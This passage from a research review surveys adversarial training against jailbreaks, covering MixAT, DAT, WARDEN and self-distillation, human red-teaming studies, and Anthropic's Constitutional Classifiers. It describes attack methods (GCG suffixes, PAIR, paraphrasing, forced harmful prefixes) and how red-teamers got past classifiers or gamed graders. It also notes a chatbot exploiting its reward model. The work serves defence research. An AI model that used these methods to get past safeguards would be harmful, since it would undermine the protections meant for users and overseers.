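| embedding noise (CAT, retrained) | 25.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 67.5 | 50.0 |
| paraphrases | 2.5 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| paraphrases and noise in separate batches | 2.5 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
| noise on top of paraphrases (MixAT) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
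| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 0.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

Training on both embedding noise and realistic attacks, in this case paraphrased requests, clearly worked better than training on either alone. Training only on paraphrases left more requests open to attack than training only on noise. Noise worked well against GCG and human-written jailbreaks, while paraphrases worked well against PAIR, which also rewrites the request.

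Most of MixAT's gain over CAT is against rewritten requests. GCG succeeded 12.5% of the time against both. Adding some GCG suffixes to the training lowered that rate to 2.5% but raised the estimated training cost from $10.6 to $80.2.

MixAT's advantage does not come from longer training, since it took 300 steps and CAT took 760. Part of it does come from adapting the attacks to the model as it changes. When the researchers generated all the training attacks on the original model, the share of Zephyr's requests open to attack rose from 12.5% to 25%. (The text of the paper gives 12.5% for MixAT where its main table has 15%, a difference of one request.)

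The second table compares the methods on four models. Each cell gives the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack succeeded, followed by the share of harmless requests the model answered.

| Model | Noise only | Paraphrases only | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 67.5% / 50.0% | 77.5% / 94.0% | 15.0% / 74.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 82.5% / 48.4% | 70.0% / 84.4% | 25.0% / 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92.5% / 52.4% | 85.0% / 71.6% | 15.0% / 40.4% |
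| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.5% / 42.0% | 100% / 92.0% | 7.5% / 47.2% |

Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B answered fewer harmless requests when trained with MixAT than when trained with noise, so some of their robustness under MixAT may come from refusing more requests of every kind. Zephyr-7B and Qwen2.5-32B were more robust with MixAT and also answered more harmless requests, so over-refusal cannot explain their improvement.

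Training on paraphrases alone made Qwen2.5-32B more vulnerable to some attacks. GCG's success rate rose from 70% to 80%, and AutoDAN's from 17.5% to 55%. As with the malware detectors, training on one realistic attack can leave a model vulnerable to another.

### Harmful prompts that the training data leaves out

A model that resists optimised attacks well may still answer a harmful request that has been simply reworded or translated. Hu and colleagues attribute this to training on a small, fixed set of requests. They distinguish two kinds of error. The first comes from failing to find the worst change near a training prompt, and embedding noise already reduces this error fairly well. The second comes from prompts missing from the training set, which noise around the existing prompts may never reach.

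Hu and colleagues' method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), generates new prompts from harmful answers. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in blanks anywhere in a text, whereas an ordinary language model writes from left to right. The researchers give the diffusion model a harmful answer and have it fill in prompts that could have led to that answer. For each of 100 kinds of harmful behaviour, they generate 1,000 prompts and keep the 16 that work best against the model they want to harden. They then train that model on these 1,600 prompts using continuous adversarial training.

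They also drop the limit $\varepsilon$ on the embedding noise, so only the number of search steps limits its size. In the two-feature malware example, a larger limit ruined the detector because the perturbed malware came to look harmless. That danger seems smaller here because the search always optimises for a harmful answer, and a further loss term keeps the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary conversations.

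The typed prompts are realistic attacks in that they are feasible and tested, and the noise added to them is synthetic, as in MixAT. Hu and colleagues compared DAT with CAT using the same number of weight updates. They tuned the settings on CAT, then reused them for DAT. They report that DAT was considerably more robust, which again suggests that varied text improves robustness in a way that noise alone does not.

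They offer a theorem to support the approach. Let $R_{\text{pop}}$ be the average worst-case loss over all naturally occurring harmful prompts and $R_{\text{diff}}$ the same average over the diffusion model's prompts. If the loss never exceeds $M$, then

$$|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{diff}}| \le 2Md,$$

where $d$ measures how far the diffusion model's prompts differ in distribution from natural ones. If $d$ were zero, training on generated prompts would be as good as training on the real distribution. But the theorem doesn't say how large $d$ is, and a loss based on log-probabilities has no built-in maximum. It also concerns averages, while an attacker looks for the rare prompts that work.

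### Giving more weight to the hardest examples

In May 2026, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, changed how the training combines its losses and left the attacks as they were. CAT averages the loss over all attacked examples, so a few bad failures can disappear among many successes. Their method, WARDEN, replaces the average with

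$$\tau \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{L/\tau}\big],$$

plus a term that helps to set $\tau$ during training. Suppose four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. With $\tau=1$, the last one gets about 95% of the weight. With $\tau=10$, it gets about 33%, not much more than the 25% it has in an ordinary average.

WARDEN lowered the average attack success rate against CAPO-trained models from 22.62% to 12.13% on Zephyr-7B and from 44.12% to 20.63% on Mistral-7B. The reductions for CAT and MixAT were smaller because their rates were already low. One version of WARDEN cut the rate for CAT on Llama-3-8B from 6.25% to zero, but the model then answered only 65% of 40 simple harmless requests. Another version lowered the rate to 4.5% with little loss of usefulness.

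These averages cover plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG, but not PAIR or paraphrasing, to which noise-trained models are most vulnerable. Leaving those out can make a model look much safer than it is. For the CAT-trained Zephyr in the first table, the average success rate over the four kinds of attack that Zhang and colleagues used is about 3%, yet 67.5% of the requests got through under at least one attack. Weighting the hard examples more heavily may also help with rewritten requests, but these tests don't measure that.

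### Learning to recover from a bad start

*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) examines the responses a model learns to produce rather than how attacks reach it. CAT and DAT both train the model towards a fixed refusal. Of 100,000 answers that Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled from a DAT-trained Qwen model, 99.66% were the same sentence. When they forced the model to begin with eight tokens of a harmful answer, it no longer refused directly. It usually produced broken text and sometimes complied.

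Their October 2026 method, adversarial self-distillation (ASD), uses two copies of the same model. The student receives an attacked request and writes an answer. The teacher receives the original request, which it is more likely to refuse, and computes which token it would write next at every point in the student's answer. Training on the answers that a judge rates harmful then reduces

$$\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

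where $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token $v$. The student is thus trained to turn back from harmful answers that it has already begun, as well as to refuse at the outset.

ASD's training attacks are all text, with no embedding noise. They include GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and prompts from a diffusion model. The diffusion prompts come from a fixed set, but the researchers rerun the other attacks against the current model in each round. The table shows results, in percent, on 100 harmful requests from a separate test set.

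| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Diffusion-generated prompts | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | none | 91 | 92 | 98 | 100 | 84.0 |
| | DAT | 6 | 35 | 11 | 44 | 50.0 |
| | ASD | 0 | 3 | 11 | 14 | 31.2 |
| | DAT, then ASD | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 35.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | none | 59 | 70 | 99 | 100 | 80.0 |
| | LAT | 11 | 56 | 92 | 96 | 52.8 |
| | DAT | 2 | 38 | 15 | 47 | 42.4 |
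| | ASD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 44.0 |

LAT does much worse here than in *MixAT*, which reports 40% for a released LAT model. This is largely because the diffusion-generated prompts defeat it. The two studies also score harmless requests differently. Undefended Llama-3-8B answered 80% of XSTest in one and 98% in the other, so their figures should not be ranked together.

On Qwen, ASD resisted more attacks than DAT but refused more than two-thirds of harmless requests. It refused 80% of those with a safe target, for example, compared with 36% for DAT. On Llama, ASD answered slightly more harmless requests than DAT and was vulnerable to attack on far fewer harmful ones, so over-refusal does not explain its advantage there.

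Not all of that advantage can be credited to realistic attacks, because ASD trained on the same kinds of attack that the test used, although with different harmful requests, while DAT had never trained on PAIR. The training target also matters a great deal. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained on attacks for three rounds with ordinary fixed refusals as the target, no attack succeeded on the training requests, but the model answered only 3.6% of XSTest. In a separate one-round test of ASD, leaving out the part of the training that preserves behaviour on harmless prompts reduced XSTest answers from 75.6% to zero.

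Adding two rounds of ASD to a DAT-trained Qwen gave the lowest success rate in the table. This fits MixAT's finding that noise and text together do better than either alone. But nobody has run ASD with and without embedding noise under the same conditions.

### Why embedding noise might stop typed attacks

In April 2026, Fu and Wang proposed an explanation in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They studied a much simpler model that predicts numbers. Its "prompt" is a list of examples $(x_i, y_i)$ that follow a hidden linear rule, $y_i = w^\top x_i$, and a new $x$ whose $y$ it must predict. The model is a single layer of a transformer (the design behind most language models) without the usual nonlinear parts, and the inputs are random vectors from a normal distribution.

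An embedding matrix $W$ turns each input $x_i$ into $Wx_i$. During training, the attacker shifts these embeddings by up to $\varepsilon$. At test time, the attacker changes the inputs themselves, which represents changing the text of a prompt. Fu and Wang proved an upper bound on the model's error under the test-time attack, and this bound falls as the training radius $\varepsilon$ grows.

A standard fact about matrices gives some intuition. If the attacker changes an input by $\delta$, the embedding moves by $W\delta$, and

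$$\lVert W\delta\rVert \le \sigma_{\max}\lVert\delta\rVert,$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. If $\sigma_{\max}$ is 2, an input change of length 0.1 moves the embedding by at most 0.2. A model that withstands every embedding change up to 0.2 therefore withstands that input change too. The same reasoning makes synthetic training attractive for malware.

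The argument is weakest where it moves from the simplified model to text. The model assumes that an attacker makes small changes to an input, and that these cause small changes to its embedding. In text, swapping one token for another usually changes the embedding a lot, and paraphrasing can change every token as well as the length of the prompt. A lower upper bound on the error also does not guarantee a lower error. The result does not imply that developers should keep enlarging the noise, because Xhonneux and colleagues found that larger values of $\varepsilon$ made models more robust but less useful.

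The bound is lowest when $W$ stretches vectors neither too much nor too little, so Fu and Wang added a penalty for large differences between its stretching factors. They report that this balanced robustness and usefulness better than CAT did in tests on six language models and six kinds of jailbreak.

### Short training suffixes against long ones

*Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, examines how long the suffixes need to be when training on realistic attacks. Longer GCG suffixes are more effective, but they take more time and memory to find.

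They used a similar one-layer linear model, and represented the suffix by extra examples at the end of the list, each of which the attacker can shift by a limited amount. If there are $M_{\text{train}}$ shifted examples in training and $M_{\text{test}}$ in the attack, the upper bound on the error grows with

$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}.$$

The ratio is the same when training uses 10 examples and the attack uses 100 as when training uses 20 and the attack uses 400. Doubling the training length therefore offsets a fourfold increase in the attack's length. The formula leaves out constants that depend on the model and data, so 20 training tokens may not fully protect against 400.

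Fu and colleagues tested this pattern by training five real language models on GCG suffixes of different lengths. The attack success rate rose with the ratio, as the theory predicts. Training on suffixes of 20 tokens reduced the success rate of attacks with suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. Lucas and colleagues had similarly found with Windows malware that training on small changes to the code protected well against larger changes of the same kind.

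In both cases the attack is of the same type as the one used in training and differs only in size. The suffix result applies to an attacker who adds more tokens of the kind the model was trained on. It does not apply to rewritten requests, which got past the suffix-trained R2D2 65% of the time in the paraphrasing test.

### Edits and insertions in models that score text

Tests on chat models always leave some doubt about over-refusal and about what counts as a harmful answer. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, February 2026) avoids both problems by studying models that score texts. It covers retrievers and rerankers, which rank search results, and reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers during training. Most of the attacks succeed when an irrelevant or inferior text outscores the better one.

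The researchers trained each model separately on embedding noise, simple character and word edits, token swaps chosen with the model's gradient, and inserted content, and also on all four combined. The table shows attack success rates for the reranker. An inserted-sentence attack succeeds if adding unrelated content to a relevant passage raises the passage's score.

| Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Inserted sentence | Inserted search query |
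|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 94.2% | 97.9% | 21.1% | 3.08% |
| embedding noise | 91.1% | 97.6% | 20.1% | 3.29% |
| simple edits | 75.6% | 95.2% | 23.0% | 3.05% |
| gradient-guided swaps | 85.2% | 88.3% | 21.8% | 2.96% |
| inserted content | 96.2% | 100% | 0.20% | 0.03% |
| combination | 80.8% | 94.5% | 0.32% | 0.03% |

The success rates for edits are high because the attacker may make up to 512 rounds of changes, so Tamber and colleagues also counted how many rounds it needed. Gradient-guided token swaps took an average of 62 rounds against the original reranker, 76 after training on embedding noise and 178 after training on such swaps. Training on embedding noise therefore makes token edits harder, but much less so than training on the edits themselves.

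Training on noise or token edits did not reliably protect models against inserted content. Stronger training on simple edits made the reranker more vulnerable to inserted sentences. Training on insertions almost eliminated that problem but made the reranker slightly easier to attack with edits. For the reward model, however, training on insertions protected against edits better than training on noise did.

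Training on paraphrases helped little in Tamber and colleagues' study, unlike in MixAT, but the two studies used paraphrases differently. MixAT rewrites harmful requests to get past a refusal, while Tamber and colleagues trained their models to give a passage and its paraphrase similar scores, and did not test them on adversarial paraphrases.

Combined training generally gave the most robustness, although training on a single attack sometimes protected better against that attack. It did not make the retriever or reranker worse at ordinary ranking, and the reranker's average score rose from 61.5 to 62.4. The over-refusal in chat models may therefore have more to do with how they learn to refuse than with adversarial training itself.

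Tamber and colleagues also used the hardened reward models to train chatbots, a setting in which the chatbot acts as the attacker because it is rewarded for any answer that scores well, even a bad one. They trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one with an ordinary reward model and one with a reward model given the combined training at medium strength. With a weaker limit on how far the chatbot could drift from its original behaviour, a judge model preferred the answers of the chatbot trained with the hardened reward model in 46.3% of comparisons and those of the other chatbot in 42.6%. With a stronger limit, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%.

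## Classifiers trained on attacks written by people

Software generated nearly all the training attacks described so far. A developer can also pay people to attack a model and then train it on the attacks that succeed. Text attacks made this way are feasible because a person typed them, and other people can check whether they still do harm. But they are slow to produce. The malware attack that Dyrmishi and colleagues used took 45 seconds per file, while the contractors in the best-documented experiment with human attackers needed at least 13 minutes per successful attack. Most of the evidence on whether such examples are worth collecting dates from 2019 to 2022 and concerns classifiers that are tiny by current standards.

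### Keeping injuries out of stories

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), most of whom worked at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reported that experiment in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They wanted a classifier that would almost never fail. A language model continued pieces of fan fiction by one sentence, and the classifier had to block any continuation that described or implied a new physical injury. They chose injuries arbitrarily, as something people can recognise without special training.

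The researchers trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 labelled story excerpts, then collected three kinds of attack on it. Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand while watching the classifier's score. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, paraphrased these, and they kept 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier failed to reject. Contractors made another 4,904 examples by rewriting excerpts that described injuries, using a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

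Separate labellers checked all of these and often disagreed with the attackers. They marked 46% of the handwritten examples, 21% of the paraphrases and 62% of the tool-assisted rewrites as injurious. So only about 6,400 of the roughly 18,900 adversarial examples were clearly successful attacks.

The researchers trained a new classifier after adding each kind of attack, and kept the training set the same size by removing an equal number of ordinary examples. They tested all four classifiers on 100,033 continuations that nobody had tried to make difficult, 2,447 of which contained an injury.

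| Training data | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | Harmless continuations blocked |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary excerpts | 2 | 25.5% |
| plus handwritten attacks | 3 | 27.0% |
| plus paraphrases | 2 | 27.8% |
| plus tool-assisted rewrites | 2 | 24.5% |

The first version of the paper highlighted a fall in the share of injurious continuations from 2.4% to 0.003%. That is a real result, but the baseline classifier achieved it before any adversarial training. It let through 2 injurious continuations and about three-quarters of the 97,586 harmless ones, so the failure rate among accepted continuations was

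$$\frac{2}{2+97{,}586\times(1-0.255)}\approx 0.003\%.$$

The rate is so low mostly because the classifier blocked anything to which it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious. Blocking a quarter of harmless text does little harm here, because the language model can write another sentence, and raters liked the filtered stories almost as much as the unfiltered ones. A website that blocked a quarter of its users' harmless posts would soon lose users.

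This test also cannot show whether adversarial training helped on ordinary text, because even halving the true failure rate would have reduced the expected number of misses only from two to one.

### Time to find a failure

At a failure rate of 0.003%, a person would have to read, on average, more than 30,000 randomly chosen accepted continuations to find one failure. Ziegler and colleagues therefore also measured how long a contractor took to produce a failure on purpose. The table gives the average time, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

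| Classifier attacked | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| baseline | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| trained on all three attacks | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

In the main experiment, contractors used the tool against a classifier that the researchers picked at random each day without telling them which it was. The time contractors took to find each failure rose with every kind of attack added to the training, and had doubled by the end. Rewrites aimed at the earlier classifiers mostly failed against the final one, while rewrites aimed at the final one worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. Training apparently removed some weaknesses without creating many new ones.

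Time has an advantage over attack success rate as a measure of robustness because it doesn't require a fixed list of attacks, so people can try anything they think of. The developer can also compare the time an attack takes with what an attacker stands to gain, and 44 minutes is not long for anyone with a serious motive.

But the result depends on who is attacking and what they count as a success. The contractors were told to push the classifier's score as low as possible while still describing an injury, and most of them submitted borderline cases. One typical example only hinted that somebody had cut a throat the day before. Using the same tool, a member of the research team took about 40 minutes to find a far more blatant example that the final classifier missed. A character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, yet the classifier gave the text a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. An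 average attack time also combines the time needed to discover a weakness with the time needed to exploit it again, which may be much shorter.

### How the researchers qualified their claims

The blatant failure comes from *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, which Redwood Research published in September 2022, four months after the first version of the paper. The post describes the original announcement as "too positive". Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on random text or eliminated the worst failures. The first version of the paper also reported, from an informal experiment, that the tool let contractors produce attacks ten times as fast, but in the more careful comparison above, they were only 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast.

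The researchers also question what the doubling in time means. Many contractors found a simple tactic and used it repeatedly, and the researchers updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted rewrites, so an old tactic could keep working for a long time. They suspect that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning telltale signs of their own attacks. The same worry applies to the PDF detectors trained on EvadeML.

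In a follow-up test with the threshold at 50%, the classifier classified more than 99% of held-out rewrites as harmless, although labellers had marked about two-thirds of them as injurious. Training must have raised the scores of many attacks past 0.2%, but the classifier was still far from recognising them as injuries. The researchers blame the model's small size (304 million parameters). They think they made too many avoidable mistakes for the project to be evidence that adversarial training cannot work.

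### Collecting attacks in rounds

If one problem was that the model stayed the same for too long, one remedy is to retrain it more often. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, had already done this with a classifier of offensive messages. They started with a small language model, BERT, trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers then submitted messages that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. After every 1,000 successes, the researchers retrained the classifier and asked for 1,000 more.

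Workers could earn up to five points each by fooling the classifier, with two tries per point. They averaged 4.56 points in the first round, 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

The study also has a control group, which Ziegler and colleagues' study lacks. Other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without trying to fool a model, and the researchers trained a second series of classifiers on those. The table shows $F_1$ scores for offensive messages after three rounds.

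| Tested on | Wikipedia comments only | Plus ordinary offensive messages | Plus adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| adversarial messages | 0.0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

The zero is by design, since every adversarial message had to fool the original classifier. Training on adversarial messages clearly helped against other adversarial messages, and training on the same number of ordinary ones helped much less. But the classifier trained on adversarial messages did worse on the other two tests, partly because of false alarms. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that, for every 100 offensive Wikipedia comments in the test set, the original classifier wrongly flagged about 14 harmless ones. This rose to about 18 after training on ordinary messages and 35 after training on adversarial ones.

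The classifiers were also robust only to the kind of attack the workers had been asked to write. When Dinan and colleagues let the workers reply within a conversation, where a harmless sentence could become offensive in context, the average score against the best classifier went back up to 2.89.

*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) used 20 trained annotators instead of a crowd to attack a detector of online hate. Over four rounds and about four months, they wrote 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful. From the second round on, half of the entries were minimal edits that reversed the correct label, for example by changing the target of an insult from an ethnic group to the local council. The share of entries that fooled the current model fell from 54.7% in the first round to 34.3% in the second, 27.8% in the third and 27.7% in the fourth.

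The detector may still have been improving when the results levelled off, because the annotators were also getting better at the job and, in the last two rounds, looked at real hate forums for ideas. On the test set from the fourth round, the average of the $F_1$ scores for hateful and harmless text rose from 60.9 for the first model to 76.0 for the last, though the third model had already reached 74.8.

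On HateCheck, a separate set of 3,728 test cases, accuracy rose from 60% to 95%. Vidgen and colleagues warn that this may not be independent evidence that the training carried over to unfamiliar text. In the second round, they had given annotators a list of known weaknesses to target, and HateCheck tests for similar ones. The study also had no control group writing hateful text without a model to beat. Forty thousand carefully labelled entries might have improved the detector a good deal even if the annotators had not been trying to fool a model.

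### A randomised comparison

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) is the most carefully controlled study of the group. It tested models that answer questions about short Wikipedia passages, not detectors that people are trying to evade. The researchers randomly assigned workers to write questions meant to fool BERT, questions meant to fool another model, ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model involved. All three groups saw the same 10,000 passages. Over seven months, 741 people wrote more than 150,000 questions, at a cost of about $50,000.

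Some passages are easier to write hard questions about than others, so the researchers took the same number of questions about each passage for every training set. If three of the five adversarial questions about a passage had fooled the model, they used those three in one training set, three random adversarial questions in another and three ordinary questions in a third. The table shows the percentage of questions that RoBERTa, a model no worker had tried to fool, answered exactly right after training on each set of about 11,300 questions.

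| Trained on | Questions that fooled BERT | Random adversarial questions | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| questions that fooled BERT | 49.2 | 64.9 | 67.9 |
| random adversarial questions | 48.0 | 70.3 | 72.5 |
| ordinary questions | 42.9 | 67.0 | 74.4 |

Models did best on the kind of question they were trained on. On adversarial tests that other researchers had collected earlier, training on the questions that fooled BERT beat training on ordinary ones by 6 to 9 points. But the questions workers wrote to attack ELECTRA were no better than ordinary ones for training ELECTRA against those tests. On twelve question-answering datasets from other sources, models trained on adversarial questions usually did worse than those trained on ordinary ones. Adding the original training data produced a similar pattern.

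The middle row of the table is the most useful for a developer. Training on a random sample of attempts, including failures, did nearly as well on the hardest questions as training on successes alone, and lost much less on ordinary ones. Most of the benefit seems to have come from how people write when they are trying to fool a model, whether or not they succeed, so a developer who throws away the failed attempts is probably wasting money.

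Doing better on adversarial inputs but somewhat worse elsewhere may be a good trade for a detector, because its inputs come from people trying to evade it. But the gain would not reassure a developer if it held only for the kinds of tricks that paid workers had thought of. The twelve outside datasets can't be used to check this, because they contain no inputs from attackers.

One objection to this study is that it collected attacks against models that never changed. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ask what would happen if collection went on for years. That would cost too much, so they ran many small rounds on a limited set of passages. The task was to decide whether a statement follows from a passage. Some workers wrote statements without a model, some against a fixed model, and some against one that was repeatedly updated.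 Comparing the last two groups separates the effect of attacking a model from the effect of updating it, which Kaushik and colleagues could not do. By the twentieth round, workers were submitting statements such as "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts", which test counting more than vocabulary.

The test statements concern the same passages as the training data. The design can therefore show how well many rounds cover a small set of passages, but not whether the benefit extends to unfamiliar sources, where Kaushik and colleagues found the losses.

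### Variety and repeated tricks

The argument for paying people to write attacks is that they can find many ways to say what they mean. Dinan and colleagues compared 100 ordinary offensive messages with 100 from their first adversarial round. None of the adversarial messages contained profanity, compared with 13% of the ordinary ones, and 23% contained negation, compared with 12%. More of the adversarial messages also relied on knowledge of the world or on figurative language, which an algorithm that swaps words for synonyms would be unlikely to produce.

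But people also save effort, especially when they are paid per success. Vidgen and colleagues found that some annotators were reusing one sentence pattern and changing only the group it insulted. They did this partly to cover every group and partly to exploit a known weakness in the model as often as possible. The model soon learned the patterns, so they became nearly useless as training data, and the researchers banned them.

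They then found that the detector did well on test entries from annotators whose other work was in its training data, but substantially worse on entries from new annotators. It had learned something about the individual writers as well as about hate. From then on, they took about half of each test set from annotators with no entries in the training data.

This may explain why a model trained only on second-round entries scored higher on the fourth round's test set (74.9) than one trained only on fourth-round entries (69.6). If the researchers held out different annotators in different rounds, the second-round data could have included work by people whose entries were held out in the fourth. Alternatively, the second round, with its assigned list of weaknesses, may have produced more varied data. In either case, later and harder attacks were not automatically better for training.

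So the number of examples is a poor measure of their variety. Twenty annotators with five favourite tricks each can write 40,000 examples, and a detector trained on them can still miss attacks from a twenty-first annotator. Frequent retraining helps because old tricks stop working and annotators have to find new ones. Testing the detector on attacks from annotators whose work was excluded from training shows whether the retraining has worked.

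### Human and automated attackers since 2025

Ziegler and colleagues tried to fine-tune a language model to write attacks as their contractors did, but failed. Language models can now write varied attacks from scratch, which changes the comparison between human and automated attacks, but nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains one classifier on each. Ziegler and colleagues' results don't provide this comparison, because they added the machine paraphrases to the handwritten examples and never tested the paraphrases separately.

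Recent papers mostly argue for one side or address a related question. *AutoRed* (2025) presents a system that writes harmful prompts without starting from human examples. The paper uses the system to build two test sets, of 820 and 6,342 prompts, and reports that training on the system's output makes language models safer. This supports using automated attacks as training data, but doesn't show that they are better than attacks written by people.

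*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), by contrast, cites researchers who think people are still needed because automated attacks are too limited in creativity and coverage. Zhang (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, argues that software should make human attackers more skilled instead of replacing them, as the rewriting tool was meant to do. She also notes that harmful material can traumatise people who spend their days writing or reading it, a harm that the price per example doesn't include. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compares the instructions that human and automated attackers receive, but not the value of their attacks for training.

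*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes a defence against jailbreaks, reports that training on all the successful attacks from an automated attacker made the classifiers flag too many harmless prompts. The training set therefore included a filtered selection of the attacks and nearly as many harmless questions on the same subjects, which together made up less than 2% of the data.

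## Misuse and prompt-injection defences trained on generated attacks

Redwood Research's contractors could judge their own attacks because anyone can recognise an injury. Stopping a chatbot from helping with chemical weapons is harder, because few people can tell a dangerous answer from a useless one and there are few genuine attempts to train on. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, therefore trained the classifiers described in *Constitutional Classifiers* mainly on text that language models wrote for the purpose. These attacks are artificial in origin but otherwise resemble real ones, unlike the shifted embeddings that other teams have used to harden chat models.

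### Writing attacks from a policy

Anthropic starts with a written policy, which it calls a constitution. It lists forbidden subjects, such as acquiring or producing restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as school chemistry, common medicines and cleaning products. The permitted list includes unrelated crimes like counterfeiting money, because these classifiers only have to catch content about chemical weapons.

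A language model without safety training then writes requests on all these subjects, along with harmful and harmless answers, and another model removes accidental refusals. To add variety, Anthropic translates and rephrases the texts and puts them into known jailbreak styles, sometimes combining several changes. Each altered text keeps its original label. The training set also includes harmless material from outside contractors and, in some versions, the small selection of automated attacks mentioned earlier.

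Rewriting can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, which makes the label wrong. Anthropic checked its test prompts by giving each one to a model without safety training and discarding the prompts that didn't get a harmful answer. It recommends a similar check for automated attacks used in training, because poor ones can make a classifier worse.

The chatbot has an input classifier, which reads the user's prompt, and an output classifier, which reads the answer as the chatbot writes it. After every token, the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. A user could still see harmful text before the cut-off, so Anthropic also checked how often this would have happened. Of 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, 117 were stopped only after revealing something harmful.

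### Thousands of hours of attacks on a cautious prototype

Anthropic invited 405 people to red-team a prototype (attack it to test it) and estimates that 183 actively took part. They tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. The test had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a report could earn up to $15,000. Anthropic estimates from usage logs that participants spent a total of 4,720 hours red-teaming (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

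None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions that were even half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Nine reports met that standard for more than six questions. When Anthropic required full detail, no report met the standard for more than five.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website. As with Ziegler and colleagues' injury classifier, much of the low failure rate may come from blocking a large share of all inputs. Many of the best reports exploited the grading system with long or loosely related answers that scored well without being very useful, so the scores may overstate the danger. They may also understate it, because participants got paid once they reached half the detail of an unguarded model and had little reason to develop stronger attacks.

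Anthropic also tried a sample of the participants' prompts on other versions of the system. The prompts succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with ordinary safety training, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. Even a model without safety training gave harmful answers to only 16% of the prompts, probably because participants often changed the meaning of the question to get it past the classifiers.

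To illustrate what partial protection might achieve, Anthropic imagined a project with 50 steps, all of which must succeed. It assumed that each step succeeds 95% of the time with fully detailed answers and 50% of the time with half the detail. Based on its most successful red-teamer, it assumed that the guarded model gives full detail on 60% of the steps and half the detail on the rest. The average chance of success per step is then

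$$0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.5=0.77,$$

and the chance of completing all 50 steps falls by a factor of $(0.95/0.77)^{50}$, or about 36,000. (Anthropic's simulation gives a median reduction of about 100,000.) Only the 60% comes from the experiment. The rest is assumption, and a real attacker could repeat a failed step or ask again, which would make the reduction much smaller.

### Fewer refusals, but a different test

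Anthropic then built a second system, which covered only chemical weapons and had smaller classifiers, more training data and a longer list of permitted subjects. The classifiers cut the success rate of the test jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. The test included 5,681 attempts that used styles and alterations absent from the training data.

The classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge test, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a harder set of science questions.

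Nobody red-teamed this second system. Readers of the paper's abstract could easily miss that the thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak were recorded on the first system and the small increase in refusals on the second. The 5% was measured on a fixed set of prompts, only some of which Anthropic had designed to evade classifiers. Anthropic chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks in its own dataset, within limits on false positives, so the figure may be slightly optimistic.

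### What happens without the harmless examples

In the most informative test of the training data, Anthropic left out the generated texts on permitted subjects, so the only harmless examples came from a general pool. Including those texts improved robustness by more than 40%. They presumably help by letting the developer set a lower threshold for flagging text. If a classifier gives high scores to school chemistry, the developer has to raise the threshold to avoid constant false alarms, and more attacks then get through. Leaving out just one of the three groups of permitted subjects also made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier.

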